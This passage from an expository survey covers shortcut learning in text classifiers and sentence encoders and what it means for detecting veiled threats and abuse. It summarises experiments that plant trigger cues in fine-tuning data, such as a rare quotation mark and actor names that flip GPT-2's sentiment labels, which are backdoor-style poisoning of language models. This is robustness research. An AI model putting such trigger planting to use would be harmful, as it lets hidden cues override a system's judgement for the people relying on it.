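Linear models have a different weakness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) found that when data form clusters of unequal size, the largest clusters dominate even a linear network.

Picture four clusters of messages. Direct threats and ordinary harmless messages make up 45% of the training data each, and veiled threats and harmless quotations of violent language make up 5% each. The centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another. A linear network trained to minimise squared error then gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of

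$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within cluster $i$, or how widely its members scatter. Clusters with the negative label get the same weight with a minus sign.

Let every centre lie at distance 1 and every cluster have the same variance. For a large cluster with a variance of 0.5, the weight is 0.45/(0.5 + 0.45), or 0.47. For a small one it is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.09. From these weights one can also work out how many members of each cluster end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary:

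| | Variance 0.5 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 45% cluster | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Weight of a 5% cluster | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Errors in a 45% cluster | 16% | almost none |
| Errors in a 5% cluster | 43% | almost none |

The network can classify all four clusters well when they are tight, but when they are diffuse it does little better than guess on the small ones. Giving all four directions equal weight would produce an error rate of 24% in every cluster. The network would then misclassify far fewer veiled threats, but the average error over all messages would rise from 19% to 24%. Training minimises an average in which the large clusters make up nine tenths of the examples, so neglecting the small ones can lower it.

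Cluster size also affects how quickly the network learns. In the same kind of linear network, the error along a direction shrinks over training time $t$ as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is larger for directions that belong to larger clusters. With a variance of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.46 for the large clusters and 0.06 for the small ones. When 10% of the initial error remains along the large clusters' directions, 74% remains along the small clusters' directions. A developer who stops training at that point gets a network that fits the small clusters poorly, although longer training would have fit them almost as well as the large ones.

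This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are relatively unbiased. Lim and colleagues note that the earlier theory assumed very small variances, in which case cluster size barely affects the final weights, as the right-hand column shows. The two groups also use different standards. Hermann and colleagues compare a network with the best classifier for its training data and find that the network gives an available cue more weight than it should. In the cluster example, the network already is the best linear classifier for its training data by squared error, and it still fails on veiled threats. Better optimisation might correct the overweighted cue, but correcting the failure on veiled threats requires different data, a different loss or a more flexible model.

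Lim and colleagues proved their results for linear networks, then checked them on small nonlinear networks and on image datasets. In photographs of birds and faces, the network learned the labels a shortcut would give more easily than the true labels. But they had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was to be expected. Messages also don't form four round clusters. If veiled threats are as varied as the situations people make them in, they may not form a cluster at all, and a linear classifier would then find them even harder to separate from other messages.

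### From synthetic data to language models

Sentence encoders are transformers, networks built around attention, and neither Hermann and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues tested one. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with plain layered networks on an artificial task called parity. The input is a row of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset is odd or even. Knowing any single bit doesn't help predict the label, so this is an extreme case of the tasks that Gardner and colleagues describe. Longer rows make the feature less available.

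In one experiment, five short features each matched the label 60% of the time and a sixth, longer feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both plain networks and transformers fit the data almost perfectly but struggled to learn the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long. When the weak features had only two bits each, this threshold was 14 bits. With unlimited new examples, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. Across Paren's experiments, transformers did better with unreliable features and worse with complicated ones. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. They also started from random weights, whereas a sentence encoder has already learned a lot about language before fine-tuning.

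That earlier training makes some features easier to use than others. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuned language models tend to rely on the features that were most extractable before fine-tuning, even if those features are less predictive (summarised in Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*). Researchers measure extractability by training a small classifier to detect the feature in the model's internal vectors. The faster the classifier becomes accurate, the more extractable the feature.

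Cruz and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 had to continue a review positively if a target feature was present and negatively if it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, which usually appeared with a misleading feature, the word "review" before the rating. The harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it stopped responding to the misleading feature. In three of the tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

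These counterexamples all contained the misleading feature without the target, like a harmless message that quotes violent language, and none contained the target alone, as a veiled threat does. GPT-2 still learned to handle the target alone in the rating task, but not in most of the tasks with harder targets. Adding innocent uses of violent words to a training set may therefore reduce false alarms without teaching a classifier to catch veiled threats.

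There is more direct evidence from BERT. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, fine-tuned BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether evidence supports a claim. To find likely shortcut words, they scored each word $w$ for each label $y$ by its local mutual information:

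$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor is how often the word occurs with the label, and the second is high when the word makes the label more likely than usual. A common word can therefore outscore a rarer but more reliable one. With two equally common labels, for example, a word that occurs with one label at a rate of 1 in 100 and predicts that label correctly 70% of the time scores almost 50 times as high as a word that always predicts it correctly but occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

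The words with the highest scores were mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. Du and colleagues then estimated which words most influenced each of BERT's predictions. When BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, the most influential word ranked in the top 5% by score in 25.3% of examples, and at least one of the three most influential words did in 66.0%. These figures are less striking than they look because very common words make up much of any text.

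Du and colleagues also report that BERT picks up shortcuts very early in training. They split the training examples into a half with strong shortcuts and a half with weak ones. Training on the strong-shortcut half quickly improved validation accuracy, and switching to the other half then reduced it. However, their measure of shortcut strength depended partly on how little BERT's explanation of an example changed after the first pass through the data, so it was biased towards examples that BERT learned early.

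Du and colleagues got cleaner evidence by planting a cue. They added an unusual quotation mark, unrelated to meaning, to 10% of the training examples in which the second sentence followed from the first. When they then added the mark to every example in a harder test set, DistilBERT predicted every time that the second sentence followed, so it misclassified every example with another label. A test set without the mark would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.0%.

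Naturally occurring words have weaker effects. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words instead of sentence pairs. Words strongly associated with a label in the training data raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly associated words did. For another model, trained on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2 points. The effect may be larger or smaller when the word is in a full sentence. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), a survey, describes a more drastic case. BERT had come within 3 points of human performance on a test, but its score fell to chance when other researchers removed cues such as the word "not".

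The contrastive training that produces many sentence encoders might also encourage shortcuts, because any feature that identifies a sentence's partner in the batch is enough to lower the loss. Suppose a sentence and its partner share several nouns that the other 63 candidates lack, and that this alone gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.9, against 0.2 for the others. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is about 0.00005, so also learning whether the two sentences are both requests would barely reduce it. Hard negatives make word matching less effective if they share words with the original sentence. *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* (Robinson et al., 2021) addresses the general problem, and Hermann and colleagues list it among the attempts to reduce models' preferences for particular features.

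### Actor names in film reviews

None of these experiments shows how a cue inside a sentence changes the final prediction. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens traced this step by step in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), using actors' names in film reviews. Eisenstein had used the same example of a feature that should not affect the label, since an actor's name does not make a review positive.

They took 24,862 training reviews, mostly shortened to a couple of sentences, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. In some of the positive reviews they replaced the actor's name with that of one chosen actor, and in some of the negative reviews with that of another. The altered reviews made up only 0.3% of the training set, or 72 reviews. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to label the sentiment, and tested it on about 10,000 new reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name.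 The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| | Actor linked to positive reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive reviews** | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| **Negative reviews** | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and by 36 on negative ones. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 got every review with a misleading name wrong. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label, so the cue didn't have to be perfectly reliable.

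Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because so few reviews contained the names. The experiment also shows that a rare cue can determine the label whenever it appears. Du and colleagues' ranking favours frequent words, so it could easily miss such a cue.

To find out how the names had this effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. They ran GPT-2 on a review with the misleading name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the output of one component from the second run into the first. If the prediction changed, that component had contributed to the effect. They repeated this for every component, using 200 positive reviews.

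Each attention layer in GPT-2 has several attention heads, which are unrelated to the classifier head and work in parallel to move information between tokens. Most of the direct effect came from a single attention head in a late layer, with smaller contributions from two others. Earlier parts of the network, especially the first layer, added information to the name's vector. The late heads then used this information to shift the prediction towards the label that had accompanied the name in training. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision that bypasses the rest of the review.

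They checked this by copying only these components' outputs from a run with the misleading name into a run with a neutral one. That reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews, so the path they found accounted for more than half of the effect.

Switching off the attention heads that contributed most to the label reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than 1 point. But later attention heads can sometimes compensate for the ones switched off, and Eshuijs and colleagues think more complicated shortcuts may need more targeted changes.

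The result may not carry over directly to sentence encoders. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and in this experiment it predicted the label from the last token's vector, so attention heads had to move information about the name to that position. An encoder with mean pooling includes the name's own vector directly in the average, so switching off a few attention heads might remove less of the effect.

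The remedy would also be harder to apply to abuse detection. An actor's name should not affect a review's label, so suppressing it does little harm. But an insulting word often does indicate an insult, so switching off the attention heads that respond to it would probably make the classifier miss direct insults without helping it recognise indirect ones.

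## What sentence embeddings keep and lose

A classifier tends to learn the features that are easiest to extract from its embeddings, so its weak spots depend partly on what those features are. A neighbour might receive three messages: "Please turn the music down", "Thanks for turning the music down" and "I have an exam at eight tomorrow". The request and the thanks share a topic and most of their words. The exam message may ask for the same thing as the request but shares no words with it. If an embedding mainly reflects topic, the thanks will lie close to the request and the exam message will lie far from both.

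### Nouns count most

In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) measured which shared words make two embeddings similar. They built 256 short sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes", computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and used regression to estimate how many standard deviations each shared element added to the similarity. The table compares MPNet, a sentence encoder trained on pairs, with averaged vectors from plain BERT.

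| Element the two sentences share | MPNet | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article ("a" or "the") | 0.07 | 0.37 |

In MPNet's similarity scores, a shared noun counted three times as much as a shared verb, and the noun's role hardly mattered. In sentences with a subject and an object, sharing both nouns raised the similarity by 2.98 when they kept their roles and by 2.85 when they swapped them. The scores therefore barely distinguish "The dog chases the cat" from "The cat chases the dog".

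Pair training made articles and punctuation matter much less, which is usually an improvement. But small words can also mark what a speaker is doing, as "can you" does in a request. Nikolaev and Padó didn't test such words, though they doubt that these encoders suit tasks involving negation or modality (the meaning of words like "can" and "must") without further fine-tuning. They used artificial sentences and never replaced a word with a synonym, so their results don't show whether MPNet responds to the noun itself or to its meaning.

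People also tend to rate sentences as more related when they share words. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) found a correlation of 0.57 between simple word overlap and human ratings of relatedness, and related nouns mattered far more than related verbs. Judging relatedness this way is sensible, since shared nouns usually indicate a shared topic. An encoder can therefore match human ratings well while giving little weight to what each speaker is doing.

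### What the training pairs reward

Nikolaev and Padó suspect that the preference for nouns comes from the training data, not the encoder's design. MPNet was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts from sources such as Reddit conversations and duplicate questions. In a conversation, people keep mentioning the same people and things, but what they say about them changes. The training data is too large for anyone to check this explanation by reading through it.

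Sun and colleagues make a similar argument about each main kind of labelled pair. Search data match a query with a relevant document, so a query about loud neighbours pairs well with a page on the same topic, whether the page is a complaint, advice or a joke. In similarity data, high ratings mostly go to close paraphrases. Entailment pairs often differ only in vocabulary or grammar, as with a boy "jumping on a skateboard" and a boy who "does a skateboarding trick".

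Entailment data are also limited because a hint only makes its implied meaning probable. A careful annotator should label "I have to study for an exam" and "I'm not coming to the movies" as neither entailment nor contradiction, so an encoder trained only on entailed pairs would never learn to give them similar embeddings.

Training on contradictions teaches an encoder to separate sentences that have similar wording but make different literal claims, such as "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed". A request for quiet and thanks for it don't contradict each other, so this training doesn't specifically teach the encoder to separate them. One version of SimCSE pairs each sentence with itself, so its training pairs never connect a hint with a request.

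### When wording and meaning conflict

If shared words dominate an embedding, a sentence should lie closer to one that repeats its words than to a paraphrase. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this with triplets in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each triplet has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and a distractor that keeps most of its words but changes the meaning. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" with "outside".

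A model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of triplets, the success rate is

$$SR = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\big[\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, after scaling each embedding to length 1, which ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does. If the anchor lies 0.5 from the paraphrase and 0.3 from the distractor, the model fails. A model whose three distances fell in random order would succeed a third of the time.

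The study's two dedicated embedding models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, were both near-perfect on triplets from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts in which the distractor names a different person or thing. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions with subtler changes. On these captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object of the description and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as whether pizza boxes are open or closed, or a relation, such as inside or outside.

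This split fits Nikolaev and Padó's results. A distractor about another person changes a noun, and nouns influence similarity the most. Changing "inside" to "outside" keeps all the nouns the same. The captions contain no threats or requests, so the study is only indirect evidence about speech acts. But a veiled threat and a friendly remark can also share all their nouns and differ in a detail. Rizwan and colleagues found that even large encoders often lose such details.

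Figurative language causes similar trouble. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compared expressions such as "eager beaver" with a synonym ("hardworking person") and with a word-by-word substitute ("impatient rodent"). Across 32,200 English and Portuguese sentences, the models it tested relied on superficial clues from the individual words. One-off hints should be at least as hard for models, since such hints have no fixed meaning to learn.

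### Hints and refusals

In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on requests to automated assistants. Each triplet contains a direct request ("I want to order a pizza"), a hint at it ("I am really hungry") and a refusal ("I don't want to order pizza"). An encoder that captured the speaker's aim should place the request closer to the hint than to the refusal, even though the refusal reuses the request's words.

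The four encoders did so in only 2.0% to 3.9% of triplets. Random guessing would give 50%, so their errors were systematic. Two of the encoders accept an instruction describing what the embedding is for, and they did no better than the others.

Much of this failure concerns negation, however. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the hint with another direct request for the same thing, such as "I need pizza", it was closer to the original request than the refusal was in only 19% to 24% of triplets. When they instead compared the request and the refusal with the hint, the request was closer 67% to 71% of the time. The request and the refusal have almost the same words, so wording gives neither much of an advantage, and a weak signal about the speaker's aim becomes visible.

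The researchers also built classifiers from the embeddings. For each intent, they averaged the embeddings of its name and ten labelled examples, then gave every new message the label of the nearest average. A Sentence-BERT model labelled 83.3% of ordinary requests correctly but only 28.2% of hints. The best of the four encoders reached 86.2% and 34.3%. Random guessing among dozens of intents would score a percent or two, so the classifiers did get some information about intent from the hints.

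Some predictions counted as errors may be reasonable. GPT-4 wrote the hints, and human annotators judged that 52 of a sample of 59 conveyed the intended request. "I am really hungry" could also reasonably be a request for a recipe or a nearby restaurant. Zhang and colleagues note that hints with several suitable labels may explain part of the drop.

To test whether different training pairs would help, the researchers trained one encoder further on examples generated by another language model. The positive examples expressed a request less obviously, and the negative ones resembled it but had a different aim. The share of triplets in which the hint was closer than the refusal to the request rose from 3.3% to 20.4%, but accuracy on hints rose only from 34.1% to 37.2%.

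The two gains had different causes. On a separate set of development examples, success on the triplets was 4.1% before the extra training. Training without the generated positives raised it to 22.8%, while training without the generated negatives lowered it to 3.1%. Most of the improvement on triplets therefore came from pushing refusals away rather than bringing hints closer. Classification of hints depended more on the positives. Training without the generated negatives raised it from 28.3% to 33.4%, while training without the generated positives raised it only to 30.3%. A developer who judged the encoder by triplets alone could easily overestimate how much it had learned about hints.

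### Implied meaning against a word-count baseline

Sun and colleagues tested 14 encoders on seven datasets. Three cover pragmatics, which is what people understand beyond a sentence's literal meaning. The others cover attitudes towards politicians, implicit hate speech, social bias and the political leaning of news articles. The bag-of-words baseline uses counts of BERT tokens, and the random baseline picks labels at random in proportion to how often each occurs. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. S-BERT is a small encoder from the Sentence-BERT family, Stella is the best of the encoders not built from a large language model, and the last three are larger or proprietary.

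| | Implicature | Presupposition | Implicit hate speech | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.5 | 54.1 | 27.5 | 44.8 |
| Bag-of-words | 56.5 | 75.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| S-BERT | 61.7 | 72.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| Stella | 72.1 | 81.5 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| Linq-Mistral | 80.3 | 87.7 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI-Large | 76.0 | 80.2 | 67.1 | 75.0 |
| GTE-Qwen | 73.4 | 87.3 | 65.6 | 75.2 |

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "Sam quit smoking" takes for granted that Sam used to smoke.

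Sun and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the encoders. For most tasks, they trained a head on the embeddings, following the procedure of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests. *MMTEB* (2025), a later multilingual version, describes the procedure as a logistic regression with 8 to 16 training examples per label and at most 100 iterations. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they used the same number of examples. For five of the 14 pragmatics tasks, they trained no head and counted the answer whose embedding was most similar to the question's as the model's choice.

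In their abstract, Sun and colleagues describe the gains over the baseline as "only marginal improvements". That fits S-BERT, which gained 2.6 points on average and scored below the baseline on presupposition, but it understates the results for GTE-Qwen, whose 13-point gain removed about a third of the baseline's errors, and Linq-Mistral, which gained almost 24 points on implicature. GTE-Qwen has over 300 times as many parameters as S-BERT, so its improvement takes far more compute. On implicit hate speech, the best gain was 7.5 points. The encoders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

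Some of the averages are also less informative than they look. On the sarcasm task, word counts scored 12.5%, while random guessing scored 51.0%. Without that task, S-BERT's lead on implicature shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.3, and GTE-Qwen's from 16.9 to 13.1. On one of the two presupposition tasks, nine encoders had exactly the same accuracy, 85.2%, most likely because their heads gave every example the more common label. If so, the result is not evidence of how those encoders represent presupposition.

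The individual pragmatics tasks help explain the gains. In the task of sorting texts into direct and indirect ones, word counts alone got 81.2% right, S-BERT 82.0% and GTE-Qwen 100%. In the task of choosing what an indirect remark implies, word counts got 29.3% right, GTE-Qwen 43.6% and the best encoder 56.0%, against 24.9% for random guessing. Recognising that a remark is indirect therefore seems much easier than working out what it means. The difference may be partly due to method, since the sorting task used a trained classification head and the other relied on similarity.

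Sun and colleagues' explanation is that encoders do better when an implied meaning regularly occurs with particular words or grammatical patterns. Large-scale training offers many chances to learn such patterns, especially for conventional forms. Encoders may therefore score well on average but still do poorly on one-off hints.

Sun and colleagues also answer two objections to making embeddings capture implied meaning. The first is that topic and literal meaning may be enough for search and clustering, so modelling anything deeper could add work for little benefit. The second is that a platform could leave implied meaning to a large language model and keep embeddings fast and simple. They reply that platforms often use embeddings to select which texts the larger model receives. This reply applies only to systems that filter texts this way. If the filter passes on 60 of 100 veiled threats,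 the larger model can catch at most 60.

### Missing, hard to extract or ignored

When a classifier misses a hint, the speaker's aim may be absent from the embedding, present but hard to extract, or easy to extract but unused by the classifier's head. To see the difference, suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first is 10 if the message mentions pizza, the second is 10 if it describes how the speaker feels, and each is otherwise 0. The third is 1 if the speaker wants food and −1 if not.

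| Message | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "I want to order a pizza" | (10, 0, 1) |
| "I don't want to order pizza" | (10, 0, −1) |
| "I am really hungry" | (0, 10, 1) |
| "I am really tired" | (0, 10, −1) |

The request has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the refusal and 0.01 to the hint, so this encoder fails the triplet test badly. Yet a head with weights (0, 0, 1) labels all four messages correctly, because the embedding contains the speaker's aim in a form that is easy to extract.

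If we train a logistic regression head, with weights starting at zero, on equal numbers of pizza orders and remarks about being tired, the weights grow in the proportions 10, −10 and 2 because each correction is proportional to the numbers in the embedding. The hint then gets a score proportional to −98, so the head rejects it. The third number predicted the training labels perfectly, but the head gave it little weight because the topic separated the training examples just as well. If the training data contained all four messages equally often, the first two numbers would no longer predict the label and the head would use only the third.

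Low similarity between a hint and a request is therefore weak evidence that the speaker's aim is missing from the embedding. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a comparable mismatch in real models. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special start marker, or the vector of one random token. In Electra, the average and the marker's vector were almost at right angles, but linear probes on the two performed about equally well on grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but the probes' results differed greatly. The models had not been trained on sentence pairs, and the study compared representations of the same sentence, not different sentences. Its results still show that distance between vectors is a poor substitute for testing what a classifier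 head can extract from them.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing either, since a more flexible head or more labelled examples might recover it. We can be certain it is missing only when two people send the same words, as the friend and the extortionist do.

Some evidence suggests that implied meaning is hard to extract from small encoders' embeddings. In two of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the head classifies replies with and without their implied meaning written out. Writing it out raised S-BERT's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.1%. The four encoders with 335 million parameters gained 2.6 to 6.3 points, and the three built from language models with more than 7 billion parameters gained nothing. The largest encoders may already capture the implied meaning. But most of them scored close to 88% on both versions, so something else, such as disputed labels, may be limiting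 their scores.

When a probe succeeds, the head may have found a representation of what the speaker is doing, or only a pattern of words that accompanies it in that dataset. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because a classifier based on word counts reached 86.0% on one implicature task, above both S-BERT and OpenAI-Large. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to test the head on hints with wording unlike anything in its training examples.

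Wording can affect the distances between embeddings even where linear probes identify the words poorly. Rizwan and colleagues trained such probes to identify each token from its vector at different depths of a model. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle, but distractors with shared words caused the most errors in the middle layers.

Researchers could test whether a head ignores available information by training two heads on the same unchanged encoder, one on direct requests alone and the other on direct requests and hints. If only the second head recognised new hints, the embeddings contained information that the first head didn't use. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran this comparison. The film-review experiment with planted actor names comes closest, since a misleading name overrode words that GPT-2 could otherwise use. It isn't clear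 whether the sentiment could still be recovered from the vector that GPT-2 used for its prediction.

Full fine-tuning makes the three possibilities harder to separate because it changes both the embedding and the head. The encoder receives every word of the message, so fine-tuning on hints could make a previously obscure aim easier to extract from the embedding. Fine-tuning only on direct requests could have the opposite effect.

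## How harmful-content datasets reward word spotting

Researchers tend to find and label the examples used to fine-tune abuse classifiers in ways that tie the harmful label to particular words. Classifiers that rely on those words then score higher on the usual measures.

### Searching by keyword

Abusive posts are rare, so random sampling finds few of them. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a team would have to label 10,000 random tweets to find about 100 abusive ones.

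Many teams use keyword sampling, which means they collect and label only posts that contain a word from a list. Suppose half of all abusive tweets contain a listed word. A random sample with 100 abusive tweets would include about 50 that don't, but a keyword search would return none of those. Every abusive tweet in the dataset would then contain a listed word, so if the team adds ordinary tweets as harmless examples, a classifier can label many of the tweets correctly just by checking for listed words.

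*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compares the share of hateful posts that contain profanity across published datasets. The share was 70% and 74% in two Twitter datasets that started from lists of hateful or offensive terms, and 8% in an extremist forum dataset that started without such a list. People may swear more on Twitter than on that forum, so the lists are not the only possible cause of the difference.

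Newer methods search for posts using a wider range of words. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes X-Sensitive, a dataset of 8,000 posts from X. The researchers expanded 203 seed words for attacks, profanity and sexual content into 1,322 keywords by adding words with similar vectors. They also removed words that rarely indicated harm. Dropping these words saves annotators' time but makes the dataset less likely to include posts that use an ordinary word in a coded sense.

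### What a word spotter scores

Take a test set of 1,000 posts, of which 300 are harmful. An explicit word appears in 270 of the harmful posts and in 35 of the harmless ones. The other 30 harmful posts are indirect. A word spotter, meaning a rule that flags every post with an explicit word, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, with an explicit word** | 270 | 0 |
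| **Harmful, indirect** | 0 | 30 |
| **Harmless** | 35 | 665 |

The classifier has an accuracy of 93.5%, precision and F1 of about 0.89, and an overall recall of 0.90, but its recall on the indirect posts is zero.

These scores can also lead a developer to reject a better classifier. Suppose a second classifier catches everything the word spotter does and half of the indirect posts too, but raises 20 more false alarms. Its accuracy is 93.0%, and its F1 is 0.891, compared with 0.893 for the word spotter. A developer who chose by either score would keep the word spotter, even if missing a veiled threat is far worse than checking a harmless post. The developer would see the improvement only by labeling the indirect posts separately and reporting recall on them.

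### Abuse and football

Wiegand and colleagues compared six public datasets of abusive language. The creators of three datasets started with nearly random samples and added posts likely to be abusive, such as more comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The creators of the other three chose topics, search terms or pages that attract abuse. To estimate how much of the abuse was explicit, Wiegand and colleagues counted the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words.

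They then trained FastText on each dataset. FastText averages word vectors and feeds the result to a linear classifier, so it is much closer to a bag-of-words baseline than to a modern sentence encoder. The last column of the table shows each classifier's average macro F1 on posts from the other five datasets.

| Dataset | Collection | Abuse with a listed word | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
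|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Near-random | 77% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Twitter | Near-random | 76% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Several sites | Near-random | 65% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Yahoo and other sites | By topic | 51% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Twitter | By topic | 44% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Facebook | By topic | 33% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Keyword sampling can fill a dataset with insults when the keywords are abusive, but searching by topic, using words that are merely controversial, produced more implicit abuse than near-random sampling did.

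Scores within a dataset mostly fell as the abuse became less explicit. The exception was the topic-based Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, on which FastText scored 80.5 even though less than half of the abuse contained a listed word. Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to the dataset's topics. Many of its tweets are sexist remarks about women as football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse. A classifier could therefore label an indirect insult correctly just because the tweet mentioned football.

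To test this, they collected 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". The classifier flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the original dataset lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Two people had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one person had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could also learn these people's habits instead of what makes a remark sexist or racist.

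The football test shows false alarms, but the cross-dataset losses could come from false alarms, misses or both, because F1 combines them. Classifiers trained on the first two datasets scored 85.8 and 84.7 on each other's posts but much lower on the three topic-based datasets. A classifier trained on the topic-based Twitter data lost 22 points on average, but the Facebook classifier lost only 8, so the losses don't simply grow with the share of implicit abuse.

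The datasets in this comparison also differ in both sampling method and website, so their effects can't be separated. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated them by applying both sampling methods to each of two sources. They used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on counts of words and short phrases. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling lowered F1 on both sources, but changing the source made a bigger difference.

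Razo and Kübler also asked three native speakers to check the 551 words at the core of Wiegand's lexicon. The speakers disagreed with 269 of the labels and considered words such as "aloof" and "gossip" inoffensive. The shares of explicit abuse in the table are therefore rough, although Wiegand and colleagues think the ranking of the datasets is sound.

### Names of groups and dialects

A classifier can learn to associate a word with harm because the word names a group that people often attack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Their classifiers were convolutional networks, not sentence encoders, and were trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments.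 If about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such identity terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network could have used length as a cue. The differences in false-alarm rates between identity terms shrank by 29% on 77,000 artificial sentences. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink them. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

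The study is mainly about false alarms. Differences in miss rates between the terms also shrank by 16%, but the toxic test sentences were openly hostile, so the result provides little evidence about whether adding harmless examples would help a classifier recognise indirect abuse.

Annotators can create a link between words and labels even without a keyword search. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two Twitter datasets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In one dataset, the "offensive" label had a correlation of 0.42 with African American English. They trained a separate recurrent network on each dataset, using a type of model that predates BERT and processes words in sequence. The network trained on the dataset with the 0.42 correlation wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive,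 compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, their term for wording more typical of white users.

The second network wrongly labelled 26% of the African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. But it failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, and only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English. Relying on dialect can therefore produce false alarms for one group of speakers and misses for another, though some of these misses were spam.

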